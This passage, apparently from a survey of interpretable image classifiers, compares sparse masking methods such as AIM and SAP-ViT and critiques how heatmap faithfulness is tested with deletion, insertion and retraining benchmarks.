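SoftCAM and the sparse BagNet penalise the values in an evidence map and keep the regions that remain. Two recent designs, AIM and SAP-ViT, add a small network that selects the regions. AIM, built for convolutional networks, keeps or blanks each cell of the feature maps, while SAP-ViT, built for transformers, divides a fixed total weight among the image patches.

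### How AIM masks the feature maps

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues presented *AIM* (2025), short for "Amending Inherent Interpretability via Self-Supervised Masking", at the computer vision conference ICCV. They conjecture that a network forced to select a few regions will settle on the ones that generalise best, such as a boat rather than the water around it.

AIM first runs the whole image through an ordinary network, the backbone. In most of the experiments this is ConvNeXt-tiny, which has four stages with grids of 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 cells. AIM then works back from the coarsest grid towards the finer ones, as in Top-GAP's feature pyramid. At each stage, a small convolutional network called a mask estimator computes one number per cell, and AIM converts these numbers into a mask of 0s and 1s. It multiplies the stage's feature maps by this mask, enlarges the result and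 adds it to the masked maps of the next finer stage. The final classifier uses only the sum. One version of AIM stops at the 14 × 14 grid and another continues to 28 × 28.

A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, because a slight change in the estimator's output usually doesn't change the mask. AIM therefore uses Gumbel-softmax, which computes the prediction with the hard mask and the gradient with a soft version. The image labels are the only supervision. At each stage, a separate classifier predicts the label from the masked feature maps, and its errors train the mask estimator along with the rest of the network.

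### What stops the mask from keeping everything

The classification loss does not directly reward blank cells. A mask that keeps every cell gives the classifier at least as much information as any other mask. Earlier methods, which masked feature maps on the way up through the network, tended to end with masks that kept every cell. Alshami and colleagues argue that masking on the way back down naturally produces sparse masks. On Waterbirds, AIM trained this way kept 71% of the cells, while the same mask estimators placed on the way up kept 100%. Masking on the way down seems to help, but the masks still keep most of the cells.

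For datasets with misleading backgrounds, the researchers add an area loss. If r is the share of cells that a mask keeps and τ is the target share, the loss is

6 · (r − τ)²

The target fraction of cells to keep starts at 1, so the network can begin with full masks, and falls gradually to a final value, usually 0.25 or 0.35. At a target of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.27 for a mask that keeps 71% of the cells and 0.06 for one that keeps 35%. The penalty is also 0.06 for a mask that keeps 15%, so training enlarges masks that fall below the target. Like k in Top-GAP, the target is the same whether a boat is near or far away.

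Masking during the backbone's forward pass also made the classifier less accurate. On the CUB bird photographs, accuracy was 72.8% with masks in three blocks, compared with 86.8% for the plain backbone and about 89% for AIM. Once an early layer blanks a cell, later layers can't use it. AIM starts masking only after the backbone has processed the whole image.

### Accuracy on misleading backgrounds

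Three of the tests use birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the usual version of Waterbirds, 95% of the training birds have the matching background, and in a stricter version all of them do. TravelingBirds gives each of 200 species its own type of scene in training and shuffles the scenes in the test. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the plain backbone first and AIM with a 25% target second. For Waterbirds, it gives accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies worst.

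| Backbone | Waterbirds, 95% | Waterbirds, 100% | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.6 / 92.7 | 39.6 / 74.0 | 59.5 / 77.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.1 / 76.0 | 41.3 / 52.2 | 50.2 / 65.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.6 / 82.4 | 36.5 / 38.1 | 19.5 / 44.0 |

AIM helps in every row and does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. On 100 ImageNet classes, it raised ConvNeXt's accuracy from 89.2% to between 90.1% and 90.7%. But the most striking result, a 34-point gain on the stricter version of Waterbirds, depends on the backbone. ResNet-101 gained less than 2 points there. ResNet-50 gained 11 points with a standard deviation of 9, and with one fewer masking stage, it scored slightly below the plain network.

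It is odd that any method works on the stricter version. Every waterbird in the training set is on water, so the water predicts the label as well as the bird does, and a patch of water fits easily inside a 25% mask. The preference for the bird must come from something other than the labels and the mask, perhaps the ImageNet weights that all the backbones started from. ConvNeXt's may have represented birds better, which would explain why the gain varies so much, but this is a guess.

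### Higher accuracy without a better-placed heatmap

Alshami and colleagues compared localisation with and without AIM using the energy pointing game score, which is the share of a Grad-CAM heatmap that lies inside the object's outline. With ConvNeXt, the 14 × 14 version and a 25% target, AIM raised the score from 68.3% to 75.0% on the usual Waterbirds and from 74.4% to 85.0% on TravelingBirds. On the stricter Waterbirds, the score rose only from 57.2% to 58.0%, although accuracy nearly doubled. The paper's text reports a localisation gain of about 30% on that dataset, but the largest gain in its table is 11.3 points.

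Varying the area target shows even more clearly that accuracy and localisation do not always go together. The table gives results for the 28 × 28 version on the usual Waterbirds dataset, again in per cent.

| Area target | Worst-group accuracy | Heatmap on the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ConvNeXt | 79.6 | 63.5 |
| 40% | 90.7 | 41.7 |
| 35% | 91.1 | 56.1 |
| 25% | 91.7 | 74.2 |
| 15% | 92.2 | 81.7 |
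| 10% | 92.2 | 84.3 |

Lowering the target from 40% to 10% doubles the share of the heatmap on the bird but adds only 1.5 points of accuracy. At 40%, less of the heatmap is on the bird than in the plain network, yet accuracy is 11 points higher. Most of the improvement in accuracy must therefore come from something other than the small mask.

The pyramid itself could explain the improvement, since it adds two to three million parameters and gives the classifier finer feature maps. The training procedure could also explain it. Networks with masks on the way up kept 100% of their cells and still scored 85.6% and 87.4% on the worst group, against 81.6% for the plain network in the main comparison. Those figures vary by about 4 points between runs, so they are only suggestive. The ablations in *AIM* don't include the obvious control, a pyramid without masks.

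The ablations also provide little evidence that the extra classifiers at each stage help. Removing them raised ConvNeXt's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all six settings, by 0.6 to 3.1 points, although the paper calls their role critical. On CUB, removing them changed accuracy by less than half a point.

In a user study, 107 people each saw 25 pairs of Grad-CAM heatmaps from the stricter Waterbirds dataset and were asked which heatmap in each pair focused better on the main object. They chose AIM's in 70.7% of the comparisons. This measures how well the heatmaps match what people see as the main object, not their faithfulness.

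### Methods in which people mark the right region

AIM's main advantage is that it doesn't need people to annotate where the evidence is. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used human annotations of irrelevant regions and penalised the network for being sensitive to them. Such annotations are expensive, but guidance still seems to help. On the stricter version of Waterbirds, AIM scored 52.2% with a ResNet-50, compared with 56.7% for a method guided by a text prompt and 56.1% for one guided by object masks. On the usual version, also with a ResNet-50, a method that uses group labels reached 91.4%, while AIM's best was 77.3%. AIM exceeds all of these figures only with ConvNeXt, which is a stronger backbone.

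### A kept cell can still carry the background

Alshami and colleagues describe the relation between mask and prediction as "what you see causes what you get". This is true of cells, because a blanked cell adds nothing to its stage's output. But the backbone mixes information across the image before the mask is applied, so a cell on the bird may contain information about the water. The mask estimator also receives an average over the whole image, so the background can influence which cells it keeps.

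*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by giving a transformer the true outlines of the birds in Waterbirds. Accuracy on the worst group was 97.2% when the outlines were used to mask the input and 84.0% when they were used to mask the late features. The mask was perfect in both cases, so the 13-point difference probably comes from background that had leaked into the features. AIM uses convolutional backbones, where the leak could be larger or smaller.

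Their own design, iFAM, avoids the leak by using two networks. The first selects regions from the whole image, and the second receives only those regions. On a version of ImageNet with swapped backgrounds, a transformer without this restriction lost 6.0 points when the background did not match the object, while iFAM lost 2.4. Aniraj and colleagues also warn that a selector trained only to help classification may select a spurious cue or encode the class in the shape of its selection. They therefore add training terms that push the selector towards consistent object parts. AIM has only the area loss, which is the same for a bird and a patch of water of equal size.

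### SAP-ViT's patch weights

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token. Each layer then updates the tokens. A standard ViT also has one extra token that gathers information from the patches. The model classifies the image from that token alone, so its class score doesn't divide naturally among the patches.

Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, a paper on medical images, classify from the final patch tokens instead. A small network scores each token, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Write αᵢ for the weight of patch i, eᵢ for its final token, and w and b for the class's weights and bias. The class score is

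score = b + Σᵢ αᵢ (w · eᵢ)

Each term in the sum is exactly one patch's contribution, as in a CAM. SAP-ViT learns a separate weight for each patch in each image, whereas average pooling would give all N patches the same weight, 1/N.

A patch with a high weight can still lower the class score. If w · eᵢ is −2 and the weight is 0.97, the patch lowers the score by 1.94. The weights are also the same for every class. Only the full terms αᵢ (w · eᵢ) show which patches raised or lowered the score for "tumour".

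### The entropy penalty

An L1 penalty, as in the sparse BagNet, would do nothing here because the weights always add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues penalise their entropy instead, which measures how evenly the weight is spread:

H = −Σᵢ αᵢ ln αᵢ

The training loss is the classification loss plus λH, where H is the entropy of the patch weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With four equally weighted patches, each term of the entropy is −0.25 ln 0.25, and H is ln 4, or 1.39. With weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the large weight contributes 0.03 and the three small ones together contribute 0.14, so H is about 0.17. The quantity e^H is the number of equally weighted patches that would have the same entropy.

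| Weights | Entropy | Equivalent number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

This penalty, unlike the L1 penalty on an evidence map, always favours fewer patches, even when several contain equally good evidence. Zhang and colleagues accept that strong sparsity may suppress useful regions when a disease is spread out or appears in several places, and recommend adjusting its strength to the dataset.

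### Results with and without the penalty

They tested SAP-ViT on four public datasets and compared its accuracy with that of a plain ViT trained in the same way.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Plain ViT (%) | SAP-ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | 7,023 | 4 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| COVID chest X-ray | 21,165 | 4 | 92.9 | 95.5 |
| Pneumonia chest X-ray | 5,856 | 2 | 88.8 | 90.9 |
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 3 | 78.0 | 87.8 |

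SAP-ViT is more accurate on all four, though the pneumonia difference is about the size of the variation between runs. The paper doesn't give the accuracy of SAP-ViT without the penalty, so the gain could come entirely from classifying with patch tokens, and the penalty could even have reduced it.

Zhang and colleagues evaluate the explanations by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. Removing or adding patches in random order would give a difference of about zero. The last column shows the best result among four post-hoc methods applied to the plain ViT.

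| Dataset | SAP-ViT, no penalty | SAP-ViT, with penalty | Best post-hoc method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | −0.060 | 0.333 | 0.183 |
| COVID chest X-ray | 0.039 | 0.228 | 0.143 |
| Pneumonia chest X-ray | 0.054 | 0.130 | 0.248 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.103 | 0.171 | 0.163 |

The penalty improves the score on every dataset, and without it the brain tumour maps are no better than a random order. Part of this improvement arises because SAP-ViT draws its map from a fixed number of the highest-weighted patches. If an image has 100 patches with nearly equal weights, the top five hold about 5% of the total, and a map based on them leaves out almost everything the network used. The penalty moves the weight into the few patches that the map shows. A fairer test would draw the maps with and without the penalty from all the patches.

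SAP-ViT's advantage over post-hoc methods comes from its insertion scores. On the brain scans, its insertion score is 0.733 and the next best is 0.554, but its deletion score of 0.400 is worse than the 0.371 of attention rollout, a method that traces attention through the layers. SAP-ViT doesn't have the best deletion score on any of the four datasets. This is surprising because the network is supposed to depend on a few patches, so removing them should hurt its predictions badly. One possible reason is that the network recomputes its patch weights for each altered image. The weights still have to add up to 1, so when the top patches are blanked out, their weight can shift to other patches.

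On the pneumonia X-rays, three of the four post-hoc methods did better than SAP-ViT. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the evidence in these images is too spread out for a sparse map, and support this with a measure of how evenly texture is distributed. But the pneumonia and COVID X-rays score almost the same, at 0.953 and 0.949, and SAP-ViT did best on the COVID images. The researchers treat the analysis as inconclusive, which seems right.

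### Patches exchange information before SAP-ViT weights them

A transformer's self-attention layers update each token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. SAP-ViT applies its patch weights only after the last layer. By then, a token may describe a different part of the image from the patch it started as.

Suppose an image has two patches with tokens a and b. In a simplified version of self-attention, the first token becomes 0.2a + 0.8b and the second remains b. If SAP-ViT then gives the first token a weight of 0.97 and the second 0.03, the weights have low entropy and favor the first patch. But the weighted sum is about 0.19a + 0.81b, so about four fifths of the information came from the second patch.

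Zhang and colleagues recognise this problem and try to trace the information back to the input patches. After training the classifier, they train another network to estimate what each final token contains beyond its original patch. They compare this estimate with every input patch, and the map shows the patches that match it best. They describe the result as approximate and don't claim that it recovers causes.

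The map may not trace the exchange of information between patches at all. Training includes an alignment loss, which makes the estimate for each patch resemble that patch's original token. The estimating network receives this token as an input, so it could satisfy the loss by copying the token. The map would then show which patches look similar to the highly weighted ones, whether or not any information had passed between them. Removing the alignment loss lowered the average explanation score on all four datasets, but by 0.026 or less on three of them. On the brain scans, the score fell from 0.333 to 0.087, with a standard deviation of 0.158 between runs.

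The final map also no longer uses the exact split. It selects patches by weight alone, regardless of whether they counted for or against the predicted class, so an image gets the same map for every class. The insertion and deletion results are better evidence for the map than the formula is, because they test whether the highlighted input patches matter.

### Limiting the exchange to a window

Djoumessi and colleagues' hybrid network for retinal photographs adds self-attention to a BagNet or ResNet but allows less mixing between cells. Before the network computes its evidence maps, cells exchange information only within a window of 10 × 10 cells in the BagNet version and 8 × 8 in the ResNet version. This exchange uses the feature maps at full and half resolution.

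As in SAP-ViT, the score splits exactly, but only after the mixing. A BagNet cell on its own depends on a patch 33 pixels wide, and cells are 8 pixels apart, so a window of ten cells covers 105 pixels of a 512-pixel image. The half-resolution copy may extend this. In SAP-ViT, by contrast, a token can take in information from anywhere in the image.

The researchers checked the maps on 81 photographs in which every diabetic retinopathy lesion was outlined. They measured precision, the share of positive 33-pixel patches that contained a lesion, for the disease in general and separately for the severe and proliferative grades. The sparse BagNet hybrid had considerably higher precision in every comparison than all the other models, including a standard ViT with Grad-CAM. The ResNet hybrid did worse, probably because its cells already covered most of the image before any attention was applied.

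The sparse hybrid also beat the basic BagNet, and Djoumessi and colleagues take this as a sign that attention improved the maps. But the basic BagNet seems to have had no penalty, and the penalty alone had greatly raised a similar measure in their earlier work. Comparing the sparse hybrid with the sparse BagNet would have separated the effect of attention from that of the penalty.

The penalty did not harm classification of age-related macular degeneration. Across six stages of the disease, Cohen's kappa was 0.905 for the sparse BagNet hybrid and 0.895 for the dense one, while on retinopathy the penalty had lowered kappa. But in slides from September 2025, Djoumessi and colleagues list a λ of 0.00003 for retinopathy, about four times the 0.000007 for macular degeneration, so the two results don't show which disease tolerates sparsity better.

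## Why a small map can still mislead

All of these methods reduce the number of cells or patches that count towards a prediction. But a small highlight does not prove that the network used only a small part of the image, or that this part was a sensible basis for the prediction. The tests that should detect these mistakes also have flaws.

### Few cells are not few pixels

In a 224 × 224 image, one cell of ResNet-50's last feature maps sits over a block of 32 × 32 pixels. A BagNet cell depends on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so a map with one bright cell looks about equally precise for either network. But the ResNet-50 cell can respond to the whole image, because its receptive field is 483 pixels wide in the TensorFlow version and 427 in the PyTorch version. The BagNet cell can respond only to its patch, which is about 2% of the image.

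Information about a cell's surroundings reaches it through the 3 × 3 filters. Neighbouring cells at the end of ResNet-50 are 32 pixels apart, so by the formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, each 3 × 3 filter applied to that grid widens the receptive field by 64 pixels. A cell over the hull of a boat takes in values from the eight cells around it, which already include values from their own neighbours, so the hull's cell ends up with information about the water. The 1 × 1 filters in BagNets use a single position, so they don't widen the receptive field.

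A cell responds most to pixels near the centre of its receptive field, but that central region is also wide. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly the middle cell of trained networks responds to each pixel, averaged over many bird photographs. For ResNet-50, the response is roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. On such a curve, only about 5% of the cell's sensitivity falls on the 32 × 32 pixel block beneath it.

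Greater depth didn't widen the curve. ResNet-152 has a theoretical receptive field of 1,451 pixels, but the curve's standard deviation was about 60 pixels. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that the width grows with the square root of the depth. The curve is an average over many images, so it doesn't show what determined any one prediction.

Brendel and Bethge tested more directly whether distant parts of an image affect each other. They replaced squares of the image with their average colour, one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate changes in the class score must add up to the joint change if the squares are far enough apart. In VGG-16, they nearly added up for squares more than 30 pixels apart, although the network's receptive field is 212 pixels wide. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction, so assuming that a bright cell reflects only a 33-pixel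 patch is least safe for the networks people are most likely to use.

Receptive field size also affects how compact a map is. When the fields are wide, many cells can respond to the same object, so the map tends to spread. *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?* (2019) found that BagNets' prediction maps were more localised when the fields were small.

When training limits the number of active cells in a map, wide receptive fields can hide regions that the classifier still uses. Suppose the hull contributes 6 to the total of the "boat" map and the water contributes 3. In a BagNet, each cell depends on only a small patch of the image, so the water's 3 comes from cells over the water, and a penalty can clear those cells only by making the classifier stop using the water. In a ResNet-50, each cell depends on a much larger area, so the hull's cell could take the value 9 while the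 water's cells drop to 0. The map would then mark only the hull, even though a third of the score still came from the water.

The lasso penalty is 9 in both cases, so it doesn't encourage this move. A small k in Top-GAP, an area target in AIM and the entropy penalty in SAP-ViT do encourage it, because they favour fewer cells or patches. Aniraj and colleagues found a 13-point gap between masking the input and masking late features, which suggests that such leaks matter in practice. One can check a particular map by replacing the water and seeing whether the value of the hull's cell changes.

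### When a few pixels are enough

Limiting the pixels themselves would rule out such leaks, but a small set of pixels can still be the wrong evidence. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest sets of pixels that keep a classifier confident in its answer. They started with the whole image and repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose loss lowered the confidence least, ranking pixels higher the longer they lasted.

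They applied this to CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, and kept the top 5% of each image, or about 51 pixels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The first three results columns are for networks trained on full images, and the last two are for new networks trained and tested only on the pixels that were kept.

| Network | Full images | Top 5% | Random 5% | Trained on top 5% | Trained on random 5% |
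|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Four people tried to classify 100 images that kept only 5% of their pixels. They averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the full images. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that look meaningless to a person.

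The search kept the pixels that supported the network's own answer, which makes the results in the "Top 5%" column less surprising. The new networks' results are stronger evidence, since those networks had to learn from the kept pixels and then classify unfamiliar images. But the search had access to the full image and the first network's prediction, so the choice of pixels may itself reveal the class. A second ResNet18, trained on full images, labelled only 25.8% of the first one's pixel subsets correctly. Carter and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains many different patterns that a network could rely on, but the result would also fit new networks that had learned to infer the class from which pixels were kept.

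For ImageNet, the researchers used a faster search that ranks pixels by gradients and removes many at once. An Inception v3 trained on the top 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on full images. In a picture of a pizza, the pixels sufficient for classification lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in a picture of a panda they included bamboo.

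Many of the ImageNet subsets lay along the borders of the image, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. However, the faster search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the slower one had found other subsets that worked equally well. The network can make its prediction from the border pixels alone, but that doesn't mean it depends on them when given the whole image.

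The study also gives a reason to doubt that relying on less of an image is better. On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones. Carter and colleagues propose two remedies, averaging several networks and blanking out a random 20% of pixels in training and testing, and both made the subsets larger. Blanking out pixels lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised it on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%.

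Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran a similar search on 15 networks, including much newer ones, using 1,000 ImageNet images. Their program covers parts of each image in many combinations, ranks the pixels by how much they matter, and adds them to a blank image until the network again ranks the original label first. On average, this took 23% to 25% of the image for the Inception networks, 13% to 14% for ResNet-152, 10% to 16% for vision transformers, 5% to 8% for ConvNeXt V2, and 5% to 7% for EVA, a family of large transformers.

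Kelly and colleagues mostly read a low figure as a sign that a network concentrates on very little of the image, but they acknowledge it could also mean that the network works well on images that are mostly blank. The second explanation seems at least as likely for ConvNeXt V2 and EVA, because both learned by reconstructing images with large parts masked out.

The sets also differed between networks, with an average Dice overlap of only 0.14 to 0.30 between pairs drawn from the best network of each type. A compact set may therefore show more about how one network classifies images than about what identifies the object. Sets for wrong answers were slightly larger than sets for right ones, by 2.6% of the image, whereas Carter and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different datasets, and Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly and colleagues only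 required the label to rank first. The size of a set is therefore not a reliable sign that the answer is wrong.

### A sparse picture or a sparse model

There are two ways to get a sparser heatmap, and only one changes the network. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) compares them for gradient maps. Unlike a CAM, which assigns values to cells, a gradient map assigns each pixel the gradient of the class probability with respect to that pixel. This gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the pixel.

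The table gives the scores for the example image. The Gini index measures sparsity, and it ranges from 0 when all pixels have the same value to almost 100% when one pixel has nearly all of the total value. The fidelity test removes pixels in the order set by each map and compares the effect with that of using the network's plain gradient.

| Map | Sparsity (Gini, %) | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|
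| Plain gradient, ordinary training | 41.64 | 100 |
| Same gradient, sparsified afterwards | 71.53 | 17.16 |
| Plain gradient, adversarial training | 69.99 | 100 |

Removing small values from a map doesn't change the network. If the gradients at six pixels are 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, keeping only the top two gives a clean map, but it leaves out four pixels that account for 10 of the total of 19. The third map is almost as sparse with no values removed, because the network itself is insensitive to most pixels.

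The two scores of 100% hold by definition, since each of those maps is the plain gradient used as the reference. They show that nobody altered the map after computing it, but not that the gradient is a good explanation. The third map also describes a different network from the first two, so it can't explain a decision the original network made.

Adversarial training means training on images that have been changed slightly in the way that most increases the network's error. Suppose that each pixel can change by at most ε and that the gradient of the loss at pixel i is gᵢ. The worst change moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient, which raises the loss by approximately

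ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

With gradients of 3, −1 and 0 and an ε of 0.1, the increase is 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 0) = 0.4. Training against such changes therefore works much like an L1 penalty on the gradient map. Gong and colleagues replaced the fixed limit ε with other restrictions on the changes, which produce other penalties, including an elastic net.

The test used EfficientNet classifiers on ten ImageNet classes. The table includes DiffROAR, which compares how much useful information images retain after losing their highest-ranked pixels with how much they retain after losing their lowest-ranked pixels. A higher score means the map ranks informative pixels higher.

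| Training | Sparsity (Gini, %) | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.5 | 1.81 | 89.0 |
| L1, strength 0.01 | 56.7 | 2.95 | 90.5 |
| L1, strength 0.05 | 62.0 | 2.12 | 84.1 |
| L1, strength 0.10 | 65.5 | 1.97 | 78.9 |
| Elastic net, strengths 0.01 and 0.05 | 57.4 | 3.24 | 87.7 |

Mild L1 training improved all three measures. Stronger versions made the maps even sparser but less informative, with most of the gain in DiffROAR disappearing. Accuracy also fell by 10 points compared with ordinary training.

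*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) gives the link to the L1 penalty a stronger theoretical basis. Its theorem describes which classifier training produces when many fit the task equally well. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, in the limit where the amount of data and the number of hidden units grow while the permitted change ε and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss, training in this limit produces one that minimises the average L1 norm of the gradients plus a measure of the network's complexity.

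The L1 norm appears because the limit applies to each pixel separately. If the limit applied to the L2 norm of the whole change, the theorem would give an L2 penalty, which doesn't tend to produce zeros. Consistent with this, training against changes limited per pixel made the gradients sparser in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, while training against L2-limited changes or using weight decay did not. With a small ε, the gradients became sparser with little loss of accuracy.

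The theorem covers only two-class problems, and the training objective it uses matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions. Lunk and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to deep ResNets but haven't proved this.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) points out that pixels with small gradients may still be necessary to preserve a prediction, so a sparse gradient map can leave out pixels that the prediction needs. This is also why, in an earlier example, HiResCAM gave zero to a cell that the score depended on.

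Raising the cut-off on a CAM overlay is the closest equivalent of sparsifying the picture, and the lasso penalty in SoftCAM is the closest equivalent of adversarial training. The same reasoning applies, since a higher cut-off hides cells that still contribute to the classifier's output. But Gong and colleagues leave Grad-CAM to future work, so their results don't measure how much fidelity a CAM would lose.

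### What goes wrong in a deletion test

A deletion test should reveal when a map leaves out important regions. But as the first section explained, the test uses damaged images unlike the training data, and it needs a control in which pixels are deleted in random order. Even with this control, it remains unclear what should replace the deleted pixels.

The fill used to replace deleted pixels can change which heatmap method scores best in the deletion test. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the test on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 heatmap methods and 11 kinds of fill, including black, average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill.

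They also proved that the problem arises even for a linear model, whose workings are fully known. Suppose the score is 1 times the first pixel plus 3 times the second, and the pixels have the values 10 and 2. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by 10 for the first and 6 for the second, so the first matters more. If we instead add random noise that averages 0.5, the score changes by an average of 0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second, which makes the second matter more. The best map is the gradient multiplied by the pixel value when pixels are set to zero, but the gradient alone when noise is added.

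Picard and colleagues looked for a fill that removes information and still leaves a normal-looking image, as measured using the network's features. None of the usual fills did both. Most weren't even neutral, because the network assigned a class with high confidence to an image made entirely of the fill.

Insertion tests gave more stable rankings because their scores depended mainly on how the network handles images very unlike its training data. Such images contributed about 80% of the insertion score. In deletion tests, about 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly normal. The insertion tests' reliance on unfamiliar images weakens the case for SAP-ViT, whose advantage over post-hoc methods came from its insertion scores.

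A generative model can fill the removed region with something realistic, but this fails when the network relies on the background. In Picard and colleagues' example, a network recognises huskies by the snow. A faithful map highlights the snow, but the generative model replaces it with more snow. The prediction doesn't change, so the correct map gets a low score.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) nevertheless uses generated fills. It reports that when its metric and the older tests ranked maps differently, people overwhelmingly preferred the map its metric ranked higher. Like AIM's user study, this is evidence of agreement with human expectations, not of faithfulness.

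Picard and colleagues instead generate a separate fill for each network, an image for which the inputs to the network's last layer are close to zero. This gave a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training data. But the fills then differ between networks, which adds another difference when comparing their maps.

Deletion also works less well when the evidence isn't a compact object. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes the signs that an image is synthetic as a texture spread across the picture, so removing one region may leave plenty of evidence elsewhere. The paper calls such measures too fragile for ranking heatmap methods. That judgment may be too harsh for large differences that hold across several ways of filling the deleted region, but most of the differences in SoftCAM's deletion scores were small.

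### Retraining the network instead

The usual remedy is to train a network on the damaged images. In a 2019 test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers compute heatmaps for the whole dataset, remove the highest-ranked pixels from every image, and train a new network on what remains. If the heatmaps identify the informative pixels, the new network should do worse than one trained with random pixels removed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for the change in the data. However, the test takes a lot of compute because every level of removal needs a newly trained network.

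Many popular methods did no better than random in the original ROAR experiments. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that this is largely a flaw in the test, because the retrained network can learn from information that the original network ignored. Suppose a classifier recognises boats only by the water, and a faithful map leads to the removal of the water. The retrained network can learn to recognise the hull instead, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly even though it identified the pixels the original classifier used.

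Negative values cause a related problem. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so pixels that counted against the class remain, and the retrained network can learn from any information they contain. When Cai and colleagues instead removed the 90% of pixels with the largest absolute values, the retrained network's accuracy was 6% lower than after random removal, so this map had identified pixels that mattered.

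The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained network can learn to predict the class from the mask. A compact map may make this easier, since a boat-shaped hole strongly suggests a boat. One remedy is to fill the hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which hides its outline. Another is to train the test network on images with random pixels missing, so it never learns to associate a mask with a class.

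Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the final classification layer. The feature layers stay fixed, so the tested network stays closer to the one the map is supposed to explain. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes also makes the test about 100 times faster than full retraining. The shape of the kept region could still reveal the class, as it might have helped the networks that Carter and colleagues trained on 5% of the pixels.

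Another way to avoid damaged images is to remove features inside the network. *DD-CAM* (2026) searches for a set of final feature maps that preserves the predicted label, such that dropping any one of them would change it. For transformers, it uses patch tokens just before the last block instead of feature maps. Setting a feature to zero is better defined than blanking out a pixel, which requires choosing a fill value.

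The transformer version always keeps the extra token that a standard ViT uses for classification. By the last block, that token already contains information from the whole image, which may be the only reason a few patches are enough.
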